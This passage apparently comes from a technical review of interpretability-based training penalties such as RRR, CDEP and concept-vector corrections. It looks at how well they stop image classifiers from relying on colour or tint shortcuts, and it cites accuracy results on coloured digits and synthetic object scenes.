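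The heatmap penalties have a similar loophole. A detector that averages red minus blue over only the garment's pixels would meet every requirement on the heatmap, even though it uses no information about the clothes except their tint. Its gradient is uniform on the garment and zero elsewhere, so its importance mass is 100% and both the Invariance and the Alignment penalties are zero.

The other two tests are also harder to interpret for a color cast. Dembinsky and colleagues don't specify whether the garment-only images keep the tint. If they do, a network could use the tint to score well on the "garment alone". In the fidelity test, any 5% of the pixels carries about the same amount of tint. If a network uses only the overall tint, deleting pixels in either order would change its answer at about the same point, so the score would be near zero for any heatmap.

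### Correcting the color itself

An earlier comparison found a large difference between a localized cue and color. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained networks on handwritten digits with either a gray patch in a corner or a different color for each digit. For the color test, they inverted the colors. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Training | Accuracy, corner patch | Accuracy, digit color |
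|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| RRR | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Expected Gradients | 97.8% | 10.0% |
| CDEP | 97.2% | 31.0% |

All three penalties fixed the network that relied on the patch. RRR did not help the network that relied on color, and Expected Gradients reached 10% accuracy only by making the network give the same answer for every image. CDEP, which Rieger and colleagues developed, did better because they used it to penalize the contribution of single pixels, which can carry color but not shape. The network trained with CDEP still got more than two-thirds of the digits wrong.

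*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020) describes a network that mistook a zero for a nine because the zero had the color of the training nines. The heatmap highlighted the digit, as a person would want. It located the evidence correctly but didn't show that the evidence was color, so marking the digit as relevant would not have corrected the network.

They then built scenes of simple solids in which, for example, the large cube that helped define one class was always gray in training. Correcting an ordinary network's heatmaps made the relevant objects stand out, but accuracy on scenes without the misleading link rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%. The same correction helped more on a more varied set of seven classes, where it raised accuracy from 84.5% to 89.3%.

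Another of their networks first describes each object by its shape, size, color and material, so a person can give feedback such as "never use gray". That rule raised accuracy on the class with the gray cube from 53% to 83.5%, though accuracy over all three classes rose by less than two points. Someone still has to identify gray as the problem, and the network's vocabulary has to include it.

A trained network without such a vocabulary may still represent the cue as a direction in its activations, like the concept vectors in TCAV. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) and *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) describe penalties on the network's sensitivity to that direction, and their tests include a brightness cue in bone-age X-rays. The correction depends on finding the right direction, a difficulty that Pahde and colleagues described for TCAV. *Navigating Neural Space* also measures how much heatmap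 weight remains on the cue after the correction for every artifact except brightness, which it calls "unlocalizable".
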